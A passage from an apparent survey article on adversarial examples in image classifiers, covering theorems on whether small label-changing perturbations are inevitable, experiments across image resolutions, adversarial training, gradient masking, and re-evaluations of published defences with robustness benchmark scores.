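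At 16 bits per value the jumps almost vanish and the limit falls to 3.27. Without this argument, the best limit would be √634 ≈ 25, the largest L2 norm that a change to 634 values can have. The limit of 6.3 may still be loose, since even the most stable 1% of images under the brightness rule change class at about 1.1.

### The class that fills more than half the space

At most one class can contain more than half of all images, and the theorem doesn't apply to that class. Suppose the brightness rule returns "bright" only when the total is at least 1,000 above the halfway mark, and "not bright" otherwise. Almost every random image is now "not bright", and more than 99.9% of the images with that label are stable against any change to 634 values. The "bright" class is much more fragile than before, because half of its images are so close to the threshold that changing about nine values can change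 their label.

A "none of these" label naturally becomes the large class, because almost all possible images look like static and static shows nothing on the list. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) points out that ordinary digit classifiers have no such label, so they classify every possible input as a digit. Without this label, an ordinary class may become the large one. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 may label nearly all static "bird", which would make "bird" the class that the theorem doesn't cover. Adding the extra label needn't make a classifier worse at its original task, as *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018) found by training a network with random noise as an additional class.

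A classifier with a reject label ⊥ can thus be stable at most images because it rejects most of them, but this doesn't make the named classes stable. If ⊥ covers more than half the input space, the theorem applies to each named class, such as "cat" or "dog", and to the union of all named classes. For more than 99% of the images that receive a name, changing 634 values is enough to make the classifier return ⊥.

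The theorem does not guarantee that a small change can turn a refusal into a named class. The named classes may be so small, and so far from ordinary static, that an attacker would have to change much of the image to reach one. For a system that opens a door when it recognises a face, changes from refusal to a named class matter more than the reverse.

### Most images in a class are not photographs

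The theorem gives every image equal weight, and in a space with this many dimensions a count of that kind can be very misleading.

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a class could be a ball of radius 10 in L2. With 150,528 dimensions, the share of the ball's volume that lies more than 0.01 below the surface is (9.99/10)^150,528, which is less than one part in 10^65. An attacker could therefore change the label of almost any point in the class by moving it 0.01, but the centre is 10 away from any other label. If the centre is a photograph of a cat and the rest of the ball consists of increasingly noisy versions of it, the classifier is very stable at the photograph, which is the only image in the ball that anyone is likely to give it.

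The brightness rule also has this property, and it is a classifier that satisfies every condition of the theorem. Take a slightly dark photograph whose values average 0.45. Its total is about 7,526 below the dividing line, so an attacker must change at least 7,527 values to alter the label, twelve times the theorem's limit. Random static almost never has a total that far from the dividing line, but photographs often do. A classifier can therefore be fragile at nearly all images and still be stable at most photographs. The brightness rule is useless for recognising anything, so this doesn't show that a useful classifier could have this property.

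Researchers who work with real images tend to ignore the rest of the space of possible images. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023), for example, uses images that have 1,681 pixels but vary in only six ways, and describes the full space as "largely filled with noise, which is of little concern".

The weaker requirement in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* also leaves out doubtful images, because it demands stability only at confident inputs. The paper defines confidence in a label as that label's score minus the highest score of any other label. For the brightness rule, let the score for "bright" be the total and the score for "dark" be 150,528 minus the total. Changing one value moves the difference between the scores by at most 2, so every image with a confidence above 1,268 is stable against 634 changes. Only about one random image in 60 million has a confidence that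 high. The slightly dark photograph has a confidence of about 15,000, so it is stable by a wide margin.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that is stable wherever it is confident, or one that is stable at nearly all photographs. It also can't explain the altered photographs of 2013, because they lie in a part of the space too small to affect the count. Whether a robust classifier exists for photographs depends on how they are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that one can exist only if the images of each class are concentrated in a small part of the space.

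### Small changes to every value

The theorem gives no useful bound in the L∞ norm, which many experiments use. An attacker who changes 634 values may need to take each of them from black to full brightness, which gives an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. The L2 limit of 6.3 does not provide a useful L∞ bound either. A change of that size comes to about four grey levels per value if it is spread evenly over the image, but the change that alters the label may be concentrated in a few values.

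A better proof of the same kind can't close this gap. Suppose a classifier uses only the first value of an image, the red value of the top left pixel, and returns "low" if it is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise. Each class contains half of all images, so the theorem applies to both. Changing one value, the smallest possible change in L0, can alter the label of any image. But under an L∞ budget of ε = 4/255, an attacker can raise the first value by at most four of its 256 levels. Only the top four of the 128 "low" levels are close enough to cross, so about 97% of "low" images are stable. With a budget of eight levels, about 94% are.

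A classifier can have many more labels and still be stable on most images. If it checks whether each of the first ten values in the image is above or below 0.5, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labels, about as many as an ImageNet classifier. It is stable at ε = 4/255 unless one of those ten values is within 4/255 of 0.5, so it is stable on about 73% of all images.

These rules are useless as classifiers, because they would probably give the same label to a cat and a dog photographed against the same wall. But their existence proves that no argument based only on the number and size of the classes can rule out stability under small L∞ perturbations. Such an argument would also need a premise about which images should share a label.

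### When the classifier is a person

Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to human vision, since a person who picks labels from a menu also counts as a classifier. They imagine a system that someone could build, in which this person sits in front of a monitor and may leave any image unlabelled. A computer stores each answer and repeats it if the same image comes up again, so no image gets two different answers.

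If none of the available labels fits random static, the unlabelled images fill more than half of the space, and the theorem then applies to all the labelled images taken together as one class. Dai and Gifford suggest that, if the set of labels is large enough, we can think of labelled images as meaningful and unlabelled images as meaningless. In that case, fewer than 1% of meaningful images would stay meaningful no matter how an attacker changed up to 634 values.

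The proof also works if one counts whole pixels instead of single colour values, with a limit of 367 of the 50,176 pixels. That is enough for a simple sketch, or for a one-pixel-wide line about one and a half times as long as the image is wide. Dai and Gifford draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and the parachute is easy to see in both. They conclude that part of what the theorem predicts is the familiar fact that people are very sensitive to line drawings.

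The mathematics is sound, but of the two pictures, the parachute on static supports it better. A person would label that image, but erasing a few hundred pixels makes it meaningless again, as the theorem predicts. Images like this may well make up most of what a person would label, because a sketch leaves more than 99% of the pixels free to take any value, whereas a clean photograph leaves hardly any free. If so, most labelled images are static in which a person can only just make something out, and it is no surprise that small changes affect whether they can.

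The photograph with the parachute added is still meaningful, and a person who now answers "parachute" has made no mistake, because the picture contains one. The theorem concerns any change in prediction, so it applies even to a perfect labelling. It shows that correct labels must be fragile for most images in each class that occupies no more than half the space.

Line drawings also don't explain the L2 limit. A sketch that turns 367 black pixels white has an L2 norm of about 33, more than five times the limit of 6.3. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can be large in this norm and leave a full explanation to future work. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* estimates that people still recognise the object in a photograph after random changes with an L2 norm of up to about 30. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since random changes are much weaker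 than chosen ones and photographs are a tiny minority of the images in question. It also doesn't show how people would respond to the worst possible change of norm 6.3 to an ordinary photograph, which only experiments can settle.

Dai and Gifford conclude that a computer vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change, because human vision isn't. A network that ignored all changes to 367 pixels would miss sketches that people see at once, so stability against every change below a certain norm is a poor goal when the limit is that large. This does not excuse networks that relabel a photograph after a change that nobody can see, which Dai and Gifford count as a failure to match human vision. They suggest training networks explicitly on the small changes that people do notice.

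## Whether natural images escape the limits

Dai and Gifford's theorem gives every possible image the same weight, so nearly all the images it covers are random noise. A theorem about photographs must assume something about which images are likely. Several groups have proved that adversarial examples are inevitable under such assumptions, and the dispute since then has been about whether photographs satisfy them.

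### Concentration of measure

The concentration function α(ε) describes how strongly a distribution shows concentration of measure. It is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε away from a set containing at least half of it. For images whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, α(ε) is at most e^(−πε²) in the L2 norm, which is 4.3% at ε = 1 and about 3.5 in a million at ε = 2. This bound is the same for every image size, although the typical distance between two random images grows with size and is about 158 for 224 × 224 images.

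Under the brightness rule, the size of the L2 change needed to reach the decision boundary from a typical random image doesn't depend on the number of values in the image. In a random image of n values, the total typically differs from the threshold of n/2 by about 0.29√n, because the deviations of independent values mostly cancel. If an attacker shifts every value by t, the total moves by tn and the change has an L2 norm of t√n. The total reaches the threshold when t is about 0.29/√n, which gives a norm of about 0.29 for any n.

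The cancelling requires values that vary independently, but the values in a photograph are correlated. Neighbouring pixels of blue sky, for example, are nearly the same colour. As an extreme case, suppose half of all images are slight variants of one photograph and the other half are slight variants of another, 100 away in L2. The variants of the first photograph hold half the probability, and the other half is almost 100 away from them, so α(ε) stays at one half until ε is almost 100. A classifier that distinguishes the two groups can then be very robust.

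### What the inevitability theorems assume

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which every input lies on one of two concentric spheres and the classifier must identify which one. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions. The mistakes are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. Even then, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is only about 0.006, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

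*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), by Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi, makes a more general assumption, that a smooth generator produces the images from lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. "Smooth" means that moving a list by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most some fixed amount L. Any classifier of the images also sorts the lists. Because bell-curve lists concentrate strongly, if a label covers at most half of them, no more than 1% of all lists can have that label and keep it under every change of length up to 2.33. For the other lists with that label, a change of at most 2.33L to the image is enough to alter the label. A distance of 2.33 is small compared with the distance between two random lists of 100 numbers, which is about 14.

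This result concerns changes in the label, not mistakes, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It depends heavily on the smoothness assumption. A generator with a small L that makes both cats and dogs must also make a continuous series of pictures between them, and the correct label must change somewhere along that series. If there is a wide gap between real cats and real dogs, no such generator can produce them.

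Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *The curse of concentration in robust learning*, extended the argument about mistakes to every distribution that concentrates strongly enough. Diochnos and colleagues give figures for one such distribution, a row of n on/off switches with every setting equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of settings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n switches can raise its error to 50%, and one who may flip 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. With 10,000 switches, that is 117 and 234 flips. The researchers acknowledge that such bounds don't cover the distributions that images come from.

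People seem to cope very well with tiny changes to an image, even though they also make mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* treats this as a gap in the argument that any classifier that makes errors should be easy to fool with tiny changes.

### The bound for the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, needed neither mistakes nor a generator. They allow any distribution over the cube of images with values between 0 and 1, as long as each class has a finite peak density U. If every image in the cube is equally likely, U is 1, and U rises as a class crowds into a smaller region. Suppose a classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε in L2, with probability at least

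1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.)

The proof uses the fact that images with other labels fill at least half of the cube. At most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube therefore lies further than ε from all of them, and only images in that region are safe from perturbations of size up to ε. Since the class's density never exceeds U, the fraction of the class that is safe is at most U times the volume of that region.

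With U = 1 and ε = 1, the remainder is 0.69% of the cube, so at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable. But at the same ε, the formula gives a negative number once U exceeds about 145, so it no longer guarantees that any of the class is misclassified or vulnerable.

Even a slight restriction on pixel values can make U that high. A class spread evenly over a fraction v of the cube has U = 1/v. Suppose a class of 224 × 224 images is uniform except that no value exceeds 0.99996. It fills 0.99996^150,528 of the cube, so U is about 400. If all values stay in the darker half of the range, U is 2^150,528, and the bound is useful only when ε exceeds about 182, which is more than the distance between two random images.

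Shafahi and colleagues list an enormous U as one way to escape their theorem. They also consider that photographs may lie on a surface with no volume, which would make U infinite, and suggest thickening the surface with a little noise before applying the theorem. This doesn't help much, because U is still enormous with noise of a realistic size. If the noise moves each value by up to eight grey levels either way, a single photograph becomes a cube with sides of about 0.063, and its U is about 16^150,528.

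Their experiments suggest that the number of pixels is not the main problem. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The distances between images grow by the same factor, so enlargement makes no real difference. Part of the proof is that a classifier for the large images can average each block back into one pixel and pass the result to a classifier for small images.

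Ordinary networks nevertheless became more fragile on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, withstanding changes about twice as long each time the width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both have ten classes and almost the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072), but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which would give them a lower U. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can measure U for real photographs.

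### When a robust classifier exists

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* addresses the reverse question of what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Its answer uses a property it calls concentration, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call localization because it is close to the opposite of concentration of measure. A class of images with n values each is localized at rate a if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of the class and has volume at most C·e^(−an), where C is a constant.

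Suppose all images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. By the theorem, if a classifier's robust error is at most δ under an L2 budget of ε, at least one class is localized at rate ε. The robust error is an average over the classes, so for some class, say "cat", at most δ of the images are misclassified or vulnerable. Let A be the region labelled "cat", and let its core be the part of A at least ε from the edge. The core contains at least 1 − δ of the cat images. Adding a border of width ε to the core gives a region that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives the least volume that such a border can add, the core fills at most (1 − ε)^n of A's volume, which is less than e^(−εn).

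For 224 × 224 images, a budget of 0.01 on this scale is about 1.9 in ordinary pixel units. The core then fills less than one part in 10^650 of A, for the same reason that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. If the classes are equally common, every class is localized this way, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

The theorem is a little weaker than it sounds, because its assumption that no natural image lies within ε of the edge of the ball already confines every class to a fraction (1 − ε)^n of the ball's volume. The theorem adds that a class must occupy a similarly tiny part of its own label's region, however small that region is. Robustness can also be uninteresting. If 95% of the images are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" labels 95% of them correctly under any attack.

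Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small set. The converse theorem therefore also requires separation. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of it, and at most γ of the class may lie within 2ε of any other class's set. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It labels an image "cat" if the image is within ε of the cat set and not within ε of any other set. If a photograph is in the cat set and more than 2ε from the others, any change of length up to ε leaves it within ε of the cat set and more than ε from the others, so it is still labelled "cat". With δ = 1% and γ = 2%, at least 97% of images are classified correctly after any such change. The construction uses only the separation, but small volumes matter because sets that aren't tiny can hardly be far apart in a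 space with so many dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* gives an example on a sphere of radius 1. One class is concentrated around a point P, with its distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The classifier's boundary is at a distance of 0.1 from P. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, only the outermost tenth of the concentrated class is vulnerable. The other class is almost entirely safe, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is about a quarter-turn away from P. If the classes are equally common, the robust accuracy is about 95%. The inevitability theorem for spheres gives no limit on robustness here, because the density at P is infinite.

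These are existence proofs. To build the classifier, someone would have to know the sets, and for photographs nobody does.

### Localization and attacks at several resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localization and vulnerability change with image size. They shrank large images so that each picture appears at every resolution, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used different pictures at different sizes, or artificially enlarged digits. They used VegSeed, which has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, which has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, which has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

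To estimate localization, they enclosed all the images of a class in a box whose sides run along the main directions in which those images vary. They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of values in an image, so a typical side of the box has length e^(−λ). This only works if the class has more images than each image has values. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 values, so they stopped at that size and used flips, rotations, crops and compression to make at least 30,000 versions per class.

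For the attacks, they trained 192 networks of four designs on images of 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, some with adversarial training or with a filter that cleans each image first. They ran PGD in small steps until the label changed, and recorded the mean squared change per value needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table gives their figures for the most robust network at each size, with conversions to grey levels and L2 norms.

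| | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average λ of a class, 32 × 32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Average λ of a class, 96 × 96 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |
| Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | 0.000667 | 0.000315 | 0.0000711 |
| Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | 0.0000432 | 0.0000566 | 0.00000328 |
| Typical change in grey levels, 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 | 6.6 to 1.7 | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.2 to 0.5 |
| L2 norm of the change, 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 | 2.9 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

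The classes became more localized as the images grew. For VegSeed, a typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The box around the whole dataset also shrank, but the boxes around single classes shrank faster. The cube bound is useless with values like these. At λ = 0.80, it gives no guarantee until the mean squared change exceeds about 0.25, but two random images differ by only about 0.17. The attacks succeeded with changes hundreds or thousands of times smaller than that.

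The rise in λ may be partly an artefact. At 96 × 96 there were barely more images than values per image, and many were versions of the same photograph, which makes a box look thinner than the class really is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say they used the extra versions to make the calculation possible, not to represent the true distribution. Still, one would expect a real increase, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

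Attacks became easier over the same range of sizes, measured by the change per value. The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB, where the classifier has to rely on very faint cues. The total L2 norm of a successful attack grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6, while enlarging the same two pictures from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies the distance between them by about 6.25. However, networks usually labelled larger images more accurately before any attack.

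### Attacks that choose the new label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, such as "pizza". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of the cube bound, getting that label in high dimensions requires moving an image only slightly farther than getting just any wrong label. Suppose every label covers at least a fraction V of the cube. Then the images within √(ln(1/V)/π) of the "pizza" region fill at least half of the cube, and the usual argument applies from there. For V = 1/1,000, the extra distance is about 1.5 in L2 for images of any size.

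The proof assumes that every label covers a fixed share of the cube, which the paper considers reasonable. But a classifier can be accurate on photographs without meeting this assumption, since photographs take up almost none of the cube and a single label might cover nearly all the images that look like static. The proof also needs U to be bounded, which the paper's own measurements contradict.

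The experiments are better evidence. At 64 × 64, forcing a chosen label took 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack, averaged over the labels. At 400 × 400, the ratio fell to 2.25 for VegSeed and 2.63 for Food-30. For ResynthDB, it fell to 2.27 at 128 × 128 but rose to 3.90 at 400 × 400, which the researchers attributed to numerical noise in very small changes. Measured by L2 norm, the change needed for a chosen label is therefore roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as for an ordinary attack, and it was up to 2.5 times as large for the hardest label. In practice, every target label could be reached from every original label.

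### Geometry, data or networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks themselves. Geometry alone can't explain the results, because the theorems that rely on it assume well-spread classes. The data could still be responsible if photographs from different classes come very close together, since localization doesn't guarantee robustness without separation. Measuring the separation would require knowing where the whole class lies, not just a few hundred photographs from it, and the researchers consider this generally intractable.

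Someone who wants to classify 256 × 256 seed photographs could shrink them to 64 × 64 by block averaging and then use the best small-image network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change as against the small network alone. If PGD came close to finding the smallest changes, that is about nine times the mean squared change that fooled the best 256 × 256 network. The same approach would give an advantage of a factor of 3.6 for Food-30 and 11 for ResynthDB. Shrinking the images would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and the researchers' method of shrinking isn't exactly block averaging, but much of the decline in robustness with resolution still seems to be a failure of training rather than an unavoidable result of the images.

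One of their designs uses CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, and resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, so the network always handles the same number of values. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the version without any defence still fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pictures. The attacker controlled more values in the larger pictures. A small picture that has been enlarged can carry only blurry changes, so the attacker has fewer directions to choose from.

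Some networks are also provably fragile whatever the data look like. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) shows that, for any fixed input, a network with random weights, as it is before training, very probably gives a different answer somewhere close by. In the simplest case, every unit of the first layer sees the whole image, and reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The positive and negative answers then each cover half of the sphere of inputs that have the same length as the image. The random first layer favours no direction, so the fixed image behaves like a random point on the sphere, and nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to both halves.

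For an image of 150,528 values, the theorem gives a 99% chance that a change of about 3.4% of the image's length flips the answer. The concentration comes from the random weights, not the images, so the result holds even if photographs are localized. But the guarantee depends on how many values the input has at each position, so it is of no use for a convolutional layer applied directly to pixels with only three colour values each. The theorem also assumes random weights, which trained networks don't have, though Daniely cites other proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks.

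### Learning a robust classifier from examples

A training procedure may be unable to find a robust classifier even where one exists. In 2019, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues proved in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that no non-trivial set of candidate rules can be robustly learned without assumptions about the data distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit of the input.

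A row of switches illustrates the idea. There are always two candidate rules that agree on some setting z but disagree on a setting z′ that differs from z in one switch, unless the candidates are a single rule, or one rule and its exact opposite. If every training example and every test input is z, both rules fit all the examples, however many there are, so the learner can't tell which rule is true. Its answer at z′ is wrong under one of them, and if that rule is the true one, an attacker who flips that one switch succeeds every time.

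This argument does not rule out robust classifiers, since the true rule never makes a mistake. It also relies on the worst possible distribution, one that hides exactly the information the learner needs. Photographs of cats, by contrast, vary a great deal, and a designer can build in the assumption that nearly identical images share a label. The result also depends on how an adversarial example is defined. The proof counts an error when the answer at z′ differs from the true label of z′. Most experiments instead compare the answer at z′ with the true label of z, and by that definition a learner that gave every input the label of z would be perfectly robust.

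Daniely summarises two other results that rest on more specific assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training, and Bubeck and colleagues described tasks on which it takes far more computation. Both results are compatible with the existence proof for well-separated classes, because that proof gives no method for finding the classifier.

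## How robust trained classifiers are under attack

Adversarial training has produced most of the measured progress in classifier robustness. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it has raised the best robust accuracy from zero to about 74%. Many other defences looked strong in their first tests but then failed against better attacks.

### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

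minimise over θ the average, over training images x with labels y, of [the largest value of L(x + r, y) with no |rᵢ| greater than ε].

Finding the maximum inside the brackets is the same problem an attacker faces against a finished network. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so the training program uses PGD to find a good approximation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up for CIFAR-10. For each training image, the program starts from a random change within the budget of eight grey levels and takes ten PGD steps of two grey levels each. It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the resulting image. Each PGD step needs its own pass through the network and back, so a round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an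 ordinary round.

The TRADES loss adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The penalty is for any difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack, and giving it a larger weight favours stability over accuracy on unmodified images.

PGD may miss the most harmful change, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is stable. A network can also lower its training loss by becoming difficult for PGD to attack, without moving its decision boundary farther from the images.

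### Why strong-looking defences failed

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to black or white before classifying the image. A very small change to a value almost never affects the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking. But a value of 0.49 turns white after a change of 0.02, so adversarial examples may still be close by. An attacker can find them by computing the gradient as though the rounding weren't there. Defensive distillation, which the Boundary Attack defeated, masked gradients in another way.

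Gradient masking misled much of the early research. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that seven of the nine defence papers at a leading conference that year relied on it, as *MUTEN* (2021) recounts. The defences had passed tests against standard gradient attacks but failed against attacks designed for each one.

One way to detect masking is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. With ε = 255/255, an attacker can turn the image into any other image, including one with a different label, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a small network that kept an accuracy of 16% against an iterative gradient attack with this ε, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. The paper reports the same problem for PGD with the standard loss. This can happen when a network is very confident, because its loss is so close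 to zero that the computed gradient rounds to zero.

Researchers now usually test new defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth changes random square patches and needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

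AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, therefore lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any known attack. One defence on its CIFAR-10 list keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input can make the network's output jump. AutoAttack gave it a robust accuracy of 18.5%, but more persistent attacks reduced this to 7.4%. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with images designed against the network it was based on.

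### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. It makes four versions of a CIFAR image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and adds random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The network classifies all four versions at once. The idea came from the small movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

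The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog "car", the earlier layers still mostly represent a dog. They trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. Suppose five layers give "car" scores of 9, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and "dog" scores of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The average is higher for "car" (2.2 to 1.6) because of one extreme score, but the median is higher for "dog" (2 to 1). CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or another score of a fixed rank.

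Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. The changes that fooled the network looked like the attacker's target class, and they suggested that networks with this property tend to be robust.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published the re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, in November 2024. They argued that the randomness and the combining rule were both masking gradients. The noise changes with every run, so a gradient computed on one run poorly predicts the gradient on the next. The median depends on only one layer at a time, and a small step can change which layer that is. An attacker can average gradients over many runs to reduce the noise, and replace the median with a smoother rule when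 computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues reported that their adapted attack reduced accuracy almost to zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes this test's own error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of eight grey levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change could in principle reach 160 grey levels, and when Fort ran the code, it was about 16 after two rounds and 31 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and their corrected attack reduces accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

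Those figures come from only 100 test images, so the true value behind a measured 14% could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Fort ran his own attack within the correct budget on a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of a larger network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He takes this as evidence of real robustness, and he may be right that some remains, but his figure also suggests a large fall from the 48% AutoAttack had given. Accuracy might fall further, since nobody knows whether his attack finds the worst changes.

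### Scores on the standard tests

The table gives scores under L∞ attacks. The CIFAR scores are the lowest known on RobustBench in April 2026. The ImageNet scores are from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and were measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
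|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training with PGD, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest entry, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a large transformer network | 79.7% | 62.3% |

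An attack still makes the best CIFAR-10 network mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise label correctly. Much of the progress since 2018 came from more training images. A 2019 entry that added unlabelled photographs reached 59.53% accuracy under attack, and 2023 entries that added 50 million artificial images reached about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial images.

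MeanSparse is added to a network that has already been trained. It replaces features close to their average value with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. It also flattens the network's response, which masks gradients. A network with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports as the best CIFAR-10 result. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without MeanSparse. RobustBench lists two more networks with MeanSparse, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, and both also score below the originals after an adapted attack. The evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness is therefore weak.

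Swin-L is probably not the most robust ImageNet network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a huge web image dataset, beat the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points. Swin-L's score also has a margin of error of about three points because the sample was small.

All of these tests assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters. An attacker who doesn't may build adversarial images against a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine such attacks on 163 target networks. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by an average of 49 points more than the best adversarially trained substitute did. Against defended networks, even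 the least effective defended substitute reduced accuracy by about 5 points more than the undefended ones did. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, so they underestimated the threat to defended networks. The results also mean that a company can make attacks harder by not revealing whether its network is defended.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without showing what a comparable ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists with several baselines for ordinary networks: the highest accuracy ever published for the dataset, the median published accuracy, the best accuracy available in the year the robust model appeared, and the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Where no published accuracy existed for a design, Bunzel substituted a similar design, so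 the last column of the table includes only the 90 models with exact matches.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy relative to the best ordinary network | Relative to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
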